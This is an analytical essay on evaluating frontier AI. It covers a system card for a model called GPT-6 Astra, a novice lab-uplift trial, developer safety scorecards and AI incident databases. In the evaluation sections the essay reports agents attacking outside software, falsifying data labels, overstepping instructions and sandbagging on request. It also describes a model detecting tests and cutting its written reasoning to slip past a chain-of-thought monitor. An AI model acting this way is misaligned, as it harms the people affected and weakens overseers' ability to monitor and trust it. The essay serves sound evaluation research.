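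The standard harness's score is better for comparing models because every developer gets the same software. The second score is closer to what a customer could achieve with software that suits the model. The higher score matters more for a risk assessment, since an attacker would also look for the best harness. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because different software or longer runs could reveal more.

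A comparison in the Astra card separates the effect of the model from that of a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI placed four models in simulated workplaces with email, sales software and similar tools, and made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. It ran each model with and without the policy. The figures are the shares of runs with a harmful outcome that the user had not intended.

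| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Adding the policy cuts Sol's rate by more than half. Replacing Sol with Astra cuts it by more than four fifths, and doing both reduces it by 15.8 points. As in the earlier invented example with a model and its safeguards, the order matters. The new model removes 15.4 points if it comes first and 5.0 if the policy is already in place. The policy removes 10.8 points if it comes first and only 0.4 after the new model. Averaging the two orders gives

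model: (15.4 + 5.0) / 2 = 10.2 points

policy: (10.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 5.6 points

so the model accounts for about 65 per cent of the improvement. Starting from either of the other two older models in the test, GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, gives about 61 per cent. These shares apply to two particular changes in deliberately difficult scenarios. They would be different if OpenAI had compared Astra with a smaller upgrade, or had removed the agents' permissions instead of adding instructions.

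The two factors also overlap, because OpenAI trained Astra both to take care with important actions and to follow such a policy. Astra has therefore learned some of the caution that Sol needed instructions to show. A business that still uses an older model can get much of the benefit from the instructions. For destructive actions, the category closest to the retailer's deleted accounts, the policy reduced the rate from 2.9 per cent to zero for Sol and from 2.4 per cent to zero for both Luna and Terra.

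Small changes in the wording of instructions can also affect a model's behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo found no cases in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained what harm false data would do, compared with the 34 it would have expected at the earlier rate.

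Access rules can change the result even more. OpenAI offers approved security professionals Daybreak Blue, a version of its service that refuses fewer requests. On tasks that required writing code to show that a vulnerability is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4 per cent under ordinary access and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. A tester who used only the ordinary service would badly underestimate what an approved user, or someone who stole that user's password, could do.

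Some changes in a model's surroundings affect its behaviour more than others. OpenAI later built "dots", agents that run continuously and act on their own initiative. It found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour when it ran Astra in the harness for dots and in the one for its coding agent, Codex. Giving the model a simulated deadline of four minutes or a year made little difference to how often it tried to get around a warning. But when OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and last in a sequence from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent moderately exceeded its instructions rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent, so a short test would have missed much of this problem.

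### When a person has to do the work

The biology tests in the Astra card measure what the model can answer, but the threat model concerns what a novice can do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested novices' laboratory work directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The core task was completed by 5.2 per cent of the language-model group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

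The result offers no sign that the models helped people finish the task, but it is weak evidence that they did not. The percentages correspond to 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in the difference is

−1.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ −1.4 ± 7.5 percentage points

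which gives a 95 per cent interval from about −9 to +6 points. With so few successes the approximation is rough, but it shows the scale of the problem. Access to a model could have nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to over 12 per cent, or it could have made success much rarer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling, a trial would need about 640 participants, four times as many as this one had.

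The models have also changed since the trial, which used models from mid-2025. Astra scores well above the experts' threshold on virology troubleshooting, and a newer model might help a novice more than the earlier ones did. But the obstacle may be manual skill that no written answer can supply, and then better scores would change little. We cannot tell from the trial which is true of current models. Its results do show why a high score on laboratory questions does not by itself measure risk, and OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies might change its own High rating.

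### The case for testing the model

Tests of a model can be repeated in a way that studies of its use cannot, so a developer can give two models identical tasks and attribute the difference in results to the models. After an incident in which its agents attacked another company, for example, OpenAI placed vulnerable services next to extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether a model that was failing at the tasks would attack the services as a shortcut. Without the usual safeguards, Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that a test with two planted services provides little evidence of whether Astra would respect limits elsewhere, but the test does show a clear difference between the two models.

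Model tests can also reveal risks before they cause harm. While testing Astra's hacking skills, OpenAI and Irregular found previously unknown flaws in real software and began reporting them to its maintainers. Evidence from actual attacks would have come too late to warn them.

An improvement to the model reaches every product built on it. OpenAI cannot inspect each customer's permissions, but it can make Astra less likely to spend money or delete files without asking. The developer doesn't need to predict each use for this to help, although the harness results show that a score from one set-up may not hold in another.

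*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that pre-release tests cover failures that somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions, while real use can produce others. For example, testers of the retailer's model might have checked whether it could write a correct delete command, but not what would happen when a customer had two accounts under similar names. Better test questions would not solve the problem of missing context in misuse either.

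### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at high reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at high effort. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, both because of these signs of awareness and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

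Simple arithmetic shows how much awareness could distort a result. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at a rate *m* when it does not recognise a test, the testers will observe

observed rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*

In the worst case, a model never shows the behaviour being tested for when it recognises a test. The true rate of that behaviour is then twice the observed rate if the model recognises half of the tests, and a hundred times the observed rate if it recognises 99 per cent. A model might also recognise a test and behave as it always does, but testers cannot rule out the worst case from the observed rate alone.

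A test can also exaggerate the danger if a model attacks only when it knows that nobody can be hurt. In the simulated hacking exercises, Astra often said that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. AISI does not yet know how far this suspicion influenced what Astra did. It also notes that in earlier incidents other models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

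OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063 per cent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 per cent). Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness in 9.6 per cent of runs, far fewer than in Apollo's tests. The gap between the models remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs.

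That check depends on the model writing down what it has noticed, and Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than Sol's. When researchers told the models how to write their reasoning, such as in alternating upper and lower case, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The Codex study relied on the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour, so part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 might reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

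A model can also undermine a capability test by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught almost all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it sandbags without being told to. But if a future model did, its developer might choose safeguards suited to a less capable model.

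OpenAI also instructed Astra to attack one of the planted services while a monitor read only its reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra about the monitor. Astra then wrote less reasoning, sometimes none, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all. This supports the earlier argument that controls on what an agent does are more dependable than controls that rely on its explanations, at least when the action is obviously harmful.

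### Developers as their own examiners

The developer chooses the threat model, writes most of the tests, sets the thresholds, decides whether to release the model, and earns money from the release. Critics have pointed to effects of this arrangement. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected to a change in how Anthropic described the danger from new biological and chemical weapons. The earlier description covered any model that could significantly help attackers. The new one covers only a model that could replace the scarce expertise of leading specialists, which is a higher threshold. He complained that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in its own policy.

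*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that parts of the card are more reassuring than the evidence allows, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe. The post doubts that some of the behavioural tests have construct validity, meaning that they measure what people take them to measure. It also objects that models very similar to the one under test did some of the judging. A judge from the same family may share the tested model's flaws and so fail to notice them. OpenAI has the same difficulty, since it used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether its simulated tasks looked real.

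However, the Astra card also includes findings that do not help OpenAI sell the model. OpenAI placed Astra in the most dangerous category for hacking, reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and published unfavourable findings from outside testers. Independent testers can correct a developer's judgement only on the questions that they have the time and access to examine, and their access to Astra was limited. Apollo could see the model's reasoning for only two of its three days of testing, and AISI could not finish its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

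### Testing the model in use

The US standards institute NIST combines several kinds of test in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to McDermid and colleagues, this approach starts by testing models on tasks that resemble real use. Experts then do red teaming, and field testing follows under conditions close to normal operation, though usually still controlled. It also includes assessments of long-term impact.

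Each stage could reveal something different about the retailer's support agent. Model testing would measure how often it writes a faulty delete command. In red teaming, somebody posing as a customer might trick it into closing another person's account. A field test with real customers and employees might show that customers describe duplicate accounts in ways no tester had thought of, or that the employee who should be watching the agent approves everything after the first hour. Running all the stages on one system would also show whether a good result in model testing predicts a good result in the field test.

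Once models are in use, people also notice problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A test that relied entirely on automated detection could miss similar failures.

Field tests, however, lack much of what makes model tests useful. Testers cannot test two models under identical conditions, because the customers and their requests change. Logging what people type raises privacy concerns. The agent's mistakes can also harm real customers, and limiting what it can do to prevent this makes the test less realistic.

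Rare failures are the hardest to catch. In the retailer's case the agent issued a wrong delete command once in 5,000 requests. The chance that a field test with 1,000 requests would contain no such error is

(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 82%

A laboratory could run 20,000 simulated requests overnight and would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, provided the simulation included the kind of request that causes the error. The field test is better for discovering which requests cause it, but its results apply mainly to that retailer with its current permissions and staff.

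## Scorecards of AI developers' safety practices

A scorecard compares several companies and gives each a grade, while a system card covers one model from one company. The scorecard's makers choose indicators, which are questions such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. They gather evidence mostly from the companies' published documents and sometimes from a questionnaire. Graders use this evidence to mark each company on each indicator, and the marks are combined into a weighted total. A different choice at any of these steps can change a company's ranking.

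### Grading written plans

At the 2024 Seoul summit, many developers promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Some laws now require one too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral, had made the promise but published nothing, so the study did not score them.

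The 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company looks for known and unknown risks and works out how they could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit.
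- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse and measures against loss of control.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Marks range from 0 to 100 per cent, and a firm promise earns more than a statement hedged with "may". One researcher marked the governance criteria and another marked the rest. Two colleagues then checked all the marks for consistency. The table shows the six highest-scoring companies.

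| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Median of all 12 | Best mark on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 13% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 28% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 25% | 20% | 75% |
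| Total | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The last column shows that even a hypothetical company that copied the best available answer to each criterion would score only 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent doesn't measure how safe it is relative to an airline.

Some of the lowest scores were for basic steps of a risk assessment. Nine companies scored zero on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and none scored above 10 per cent. No company stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, the two quantities in the ISO definition of risk. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. In governance, eight companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven on internal audit.

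Governance has the largest gap between the median and the best available answers, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies may not have adopted practices they could copy from other industries, since banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and auditors for decades. The best available answers score lowest on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to set measurable limits for the most advanced models. If these explanations are right, developers could improve their written governance sooner than their written analysis of what their models might do.

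### Grading conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. It covers nine companies with 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence until 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators within each domain as they chose. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

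Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), with no company scoring above a D+.

Several of the reviewers' criticisms concern the distinction between a model and its surroundings. One reviewer argued that relying on research into a model's internals ignores the setting in which the model operates. Reviewers also gave lower grades to companies whose models did well on safety benchmarks but whose products had a troubling record in use, including lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments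 to pause development, a finding Axios highlighted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Grading disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what goes into building a model, such as training data and computing power, as well as the model itself and its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases.

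The average was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. On average, companies earned 27 per cent of the available points for ingredients, 46 per cent for the model and 49 per cent for distribution and use. Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two in both of the other scorecards, were in the middle group here. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release their models' weights, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out. Anyone can test an openly released model, but nobody can tell from the weights whose data went into it or who uses it.

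Part of the sharp fall from the 2024 average of 58 reflects more demanding criteria. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Stanford University (2025) warned readers to keep these changes in mind when comparing the two years. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

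A company can also earn points for transparency without having safe practices. One indicator is whether the company discloses its risk thresholds, and a company with lax thresholds can earn that point as easily as one with strict thresholds.

### How much of each scorecard concerns the model

Across the three scorecards, only four of the 202 criteria (65 + 37 + 100) measure how a model behaves.

These four published benchmark results make up 11 per cent of the indicators in the AI Safety Index. For the rest, the graders look at what a company has written, disclosed or done.

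Many of those documents are about models, however, so sorting the indicators by subject gives a different picture.

| Scorecard | Model | Deployment | Organisation | Ingredients of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, by weight | 50% | 25% | 25% | – |
| Future of Life Institute, by number of indicators | 30% | 19% | 51% | – |
| Wan and colleagues, by number of indicators | 22% | 41% | 5% | 32% |

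For the frameworks, the table assigns each dimension as a whole, with risk identification and analysis under the model, risk treatment under deployment, and risk governance under the organisation. This grouping is rough because risk analysis also covers targets for safeguards.

Of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators, 11 concern the model: the four benchmarks, the six indicators on risk assessment and the one on publishing how a model should behave. Seven concern deployment: protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use, internal monitoring and the disclosure of system prompts (a product's standing instructions to its model). The other 19 concern the organisation, including its dealings with governments. Counting the indicators on outside review, outside testing and bug bounties under the organisation instead of the model would reduce the model's share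 from 30 to 22 per cent.

The model's share of the transparency index covers the model's basic properties, capabilities, risks, mitigations and intended behaviour. Access, release, use and monitoring count as deployment. Training data, computing power and training methods have their own column because they affect the model but are not properties of it.

The Astra system card had the opposite balance, with seven of its ten parts mainly about the model. Differences in access probably explain much of this. A developer can run thousands of tests on its own model, while an outsider comparing a dozen companies will find it easiest to read their policies.

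### How weights decide the ranking

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point in the framework scores, and that lead depends on the weight of governance. Let *g* be that weight, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. Anthropic averages 29.3 per cent on those three and OpenAI 32.7, so their totals are

Anthropic: 49*g* + 29.3(1 − *g*)

OpenAI: 35*g* + 32.7(1 − *g*)

The totals are equal when *g* is about 0.19. Anthropic leads at the published weight of 25 per cent, but the same scores would put OpenAI ahead if governance counted for less than about 19 per cent.

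Other companies' ranks would change more. Google DeepMind would tie with Meta for third place if governance were excluded. On governance alone, Meta would rank ninth and Google DeepMind tenth of the 12 companies, while G42 would rise to second.

The AI Safety Index allows a similar comparison between Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba received a C− (1.7) for current harms, the domain that contains the benchmarks, and Meta a D− (0.7). For governance and accountability, Meta received a D+ (1.3) and Alibaba a D− (0.7). If a reader cared only about these two domains and gave current harms a weight of *w*, the companies would tie when

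1.7*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7*w* + 1.3(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 0.375. Alibaba leads above that weight and Meta below it. The tie point is uncertain because the institute publishes only letters for the domains and appears to round them down. Depending on the exact averages, it could lie anywhere between about 19 and 59 per cent.

Weights express a judgement about what matters, so no experiment can show which ones are right. Stelling and colleagues set theirs by how important they thought each criterion was for managing risk. The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers choose the weights within a domain, which uses their expertise but makes it impossible to recalculate a grade. Readers can check whether a ranking holds when the weights are changed within reason. Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI disappears under some reasonable weights, but both companies stay ahead of Cohere under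 any weights for the four dimensions.

### Paper and practice

A company may not do what it has committed to in writing. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A careful company may also write little down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that their criteria give credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so a company could score well with a capability threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. They argue that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a low score still identifies a framework that is inadequate as written.

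Evidence of what a company does can partly correct a score based on its written policies. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. However, the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, cannot verify most of what companies tell it, and it warns that its method may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture.

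Scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer promised to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published a long explanation of its reasons, while Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear justification when they made their frameworks vaguer. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three councils involved in safety decisions, but the later one mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind lost marks for this change, though the same councils may still meet.

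### Scoring better by publishing more

Amazon earned the highest mark for security measures, 74 per cent, with nearly three pages of detail, including the names of its encryption standards. Meta scored 10 per cent. The marks mainly show that Amazon described its security more fully, though its security may well be better too.

Scores in the transparency index show this effect directly. After the first round of scoring, companies could correct or add to their disclosures, and within weeks the average score rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. This is a success for a transparency index, because the public learned more, but a safety scorecard could show the same gain without any change in how the company trains or deploys its models.

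Scorecards also depend on companies' willingness to take part. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for reports and received seven, down from 14 the year before. Of the companies that declined, one did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought such transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. Answering the institute's own survey is one of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index.

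### The graders' own views

Some indicators in the AI Safety Index reward companies for their policy positions. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, and another is the company's stance on AI safety laws. A reader who opposes such a ban, or thinks a particular law is badly written, could reasonably exclude these indicators. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and accepts that their backgrounds influence their judgements.

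SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it graded, G42's, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every mark, so readers can look for favouritism. Even without favouritism, a framework SaferAI advised on is likely to match its idea of good practice. G42 may also find it easier to make ambitious promises than companies at the frontier do, since those companies face more pressure to carry them out.

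The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's scorecard are not fully independent. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the Index's own reviewers decide the grades. Their agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

The scorecards do not always agree. Stelling and colleagues place Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues explain that AI Lab Watch also considers research and model documentation, whereas they grade only the commitments in a developer's framework, and that Meta's commitments were more explicit than Google DeepMind's.

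### Do higher scores mean fewer incidents?

Stelling and colleagues treat the link between better frameworks and lower risk as an assumption, and leave the link between written commitments and actual practice to future work. Their scores therefore provide no evidence that a company scoring 34 per cent will cause less harm than one scoring 18. The AI Safety Index is poorly suited to testing whether better scores go with less harm, because incidents are already among its indicators and comparing its grades with those incidents would be partly circular.

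A fair test would grade companies in one year and count their serious incidents in the next, adjusting for how many people used their products. It would also adjust for openness, since a company that reports its failures may appear to have more of them. Even a moderate, real effect could easily go unnoticed because there are so few companies. With nine, the correlation between the rankings by grade and by incidents would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

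## What collections of AI incidents show about causes

Comparing developers by their AI incidents requires a record, and nobody keeps a complete one. Volunteers and researchers have built public databases, mostly from news reports. Coders read the reports and assign causes to each incident from a fixed list, called a coding scheme or taxonomy. The resulting counts record events that happened, unlike surveys, which record opinions, but they depend on which events the press reported and which causes were on the list.

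### How the databases gather cases

Sean McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation's shared accident records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how it works. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors review each submission before adding it. Each incident is a group of reports about the same event. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Most contributors had submitted only one report, while a handful, including current and former editors, had submitted hundreds.

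Aviation records contain the findings of specialist investigators, whereas this database relies on what journalists could find out. Its editors have tried to fill the gap by recording official responses from developers and deployers, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had any response.

Other collections work in similar ways. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups related news stories, while the AIAAIC Repository is a hand-picked collection of incidents and controversies. The MIT AI Incident Tracker recodes cases from the AI Incident Database and gathers none of its own. Entry dates can also be a poor guide to when incidents happened. Editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that not all of them happened in those months.

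### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Sidhu and colleagues show that legal definitions are narrower. Under the EU AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if it has led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

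California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury from a stolen or altered model, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

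The table applies three of these definitions to invented events.

| Event | AI Incident Database | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's support agent erases 300 customers' records | Yes | Only if the harm to property or the breach of rights is serious enough | No |
| The agent issues the same command, but a filter blocks it | Yes, as near harm | No | No |
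| A model in ordinary use deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Possibly, as near harm | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

SB 53 therefore covers one kind of bad model propensity before it causes harm, but it does not cover equivalent near misses in deployment, such as an excessive permission that a filter happened to make harmless. Records under SB 53 could contain early warnings about models and none about permissions, even if both were equally common. The EU's definition excludes both until harm occurs.

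Reporting rules also limit what anyone can learn about AI incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the EU requires both providers and deployers to report incidents involving high-risk systems, but requires only providers to report those involving models with systemic risk. The authorities that receive these reports have no mandate to combine or publish them, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require public disclosure, so researchers will probably continue to depend on the press.

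### How the coding scheme shapes the answer

Three schemes for coding incidents describe causes in very different ways. Goals, Methods and Failures, which Pittaras and McGregor published in 2023, records what a system was for, which technology it used and which technical failure made it misbehave. Coders mark each label as known or potential, which helps when the evidence is a news story. But the scheme records only technical causes, so its counts cannot show that management mattered.

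The Tracker classifies incidents using the AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy of entity, intent and timing, so it also does not separate the model from its tools or permissions.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose analysing incidents in terms of three kinds of cause. System factors are choices made in building the agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors.

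In one of their examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that nobody intended and left the machine unusable. The table shows how a coder might classify this incident under two of the schemes.

| | Tracker's causal taxonomy | Scheme for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main entries | AI as the cause; unintentional; after deployment | Contextual factor: more access than the task needed. Cognitive error: a poor decision about what to change |
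| Further entry, if the records support it | None | System factor: scaffolding that ran risky commands without a check |
| Remedy the coding points to | A better AI system | Less access, a check on commands, or a better model |

Both codings are accurate, but someone who counted a thousand such incidents would conclude under the first scheme that AI was almost always the cause, and under the second that excessive access was often a cause.

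The agent scheme doesn't separate the model from its surroundings either. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, which OpenAI attributed to a combination of changes in training. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations after someone changed its system prompt. Ezell and colleagues class both causes as system factors, even though the change to Grok's prompt left the trained model unaltered. Their scheme also has no main category for staffing, deadlines or regulation, although an investigator might reach these by asking why a system factor was present.

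### What 202 privacy and ethics incidents show

Hadan and colleagues (2025) report the strongest figures for organisational causes in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* They downloaded 622 reports of events in 2023 and 2024 from the AIAAIC Repository and selected the 210 labelled as privacy or ethical issues. They removed 11 duplicates, added 6 newer reports and excluded 3 that described an AI system without any verified harm, risk or public concern, which left 202.

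To check the selection, they read 20 reports without either label and found that 12 fitted their definitions anyway. If that proportion held for all 412 unlabelled reports, the study would have missed about

412 × 12/20 ≈ 247

relevant incidents, more than it included. Hadan and colleagues considered the 12 similar to those they already had, but 20 reports are too few to show that the balance of causes would have been the same.

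Two researchers coded the reports independently, a batch at a time, and met to settle disagreements. They developed the list of causes partly from the reports. An incident could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Category | Incidents | Share of 202 | Most common cause within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% | Lack of informed consent or transparency (81) |
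| Human | 69 | 34% | Deliberate abuse of AI tools (54) |
| Technical | 25 | 12% | Errors, malfunctions or inefficiency (21) |
| Developer | 10 | 5% | Functions that were harmful by design (10) |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% | Gaps in the law (5) |
| No information | 15 | 7% | – |

Legal non-compliance, in the organisational category, was a cause in 32 incidents (16 per cent). Another 22 involved poor business ethics, such as selling a product with known safety problems. Only four involved a lack of fail-safe measures, the cause closest to the retailer's missing backups and confirmation step.

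On these figures, organisational causes are more than four times as common as technical ones. The choice of subject explains much of the gap, because a typical privacy violation is using personal data without permission, which is almost by definition an organisation's decision. A rough correction is to leave out all 81 incidents with a lack of consent or transparency. Of the remaining 121, 36 (117 − 81, or 30 per cent) have another organisational cause, and at most 25 (21 per cent) have a technical one. Organisational causes still lead, but by a much smaller margin.

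The wording of the list also makes organisational causes easier to assign than technical ones. Four of the seven organisational causes are missing precautions: consent, policy, data protection or fail-safe measures. Someone classifying incidents can find a missing precaution behind almost any accident, but needs evidence that the system malfunctioned to record a technical fault.

Hadan and colleagues separately recorded who was responsible. Developers and their partners were responsible in 67 incidents, organisations and public authorities that adopted AI in 58, and end users, nearly all of them malicious, in 52. The AI algorithm was responsible in 14. "Organisational" therefore covers both the organisations that build AI and those that use it, so the 58 per cent does not show which of the two should change.

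Victims and members of the public disclosed more incidents than any other group. Developers and adopters each disclosed fewer than 5 per cent, and whistleblowers and friendly hackers together disclosed only five incidents. Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that they could see a company's involvement in an incident but not the internal decisions and management practices behind it. Their study is therefore good evidence of visible conduct, such as taking data without asking, but weak evidence about deadlines, staffing or ignored warnings.

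### The Tracker's figures

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents, all coded by a language model. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first summarises the reports on an incident and classifies the incident by risk and cause. It then rates the severity of the harm from the summary alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors.

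According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the incidents are intentional and only 2 per cent arise before deployment. A flaw from training usually causes harm only once the system is in use, so the 2 per cent figure, like the Repository's timing figures, doesn't mean that development is almost free of mistakes.

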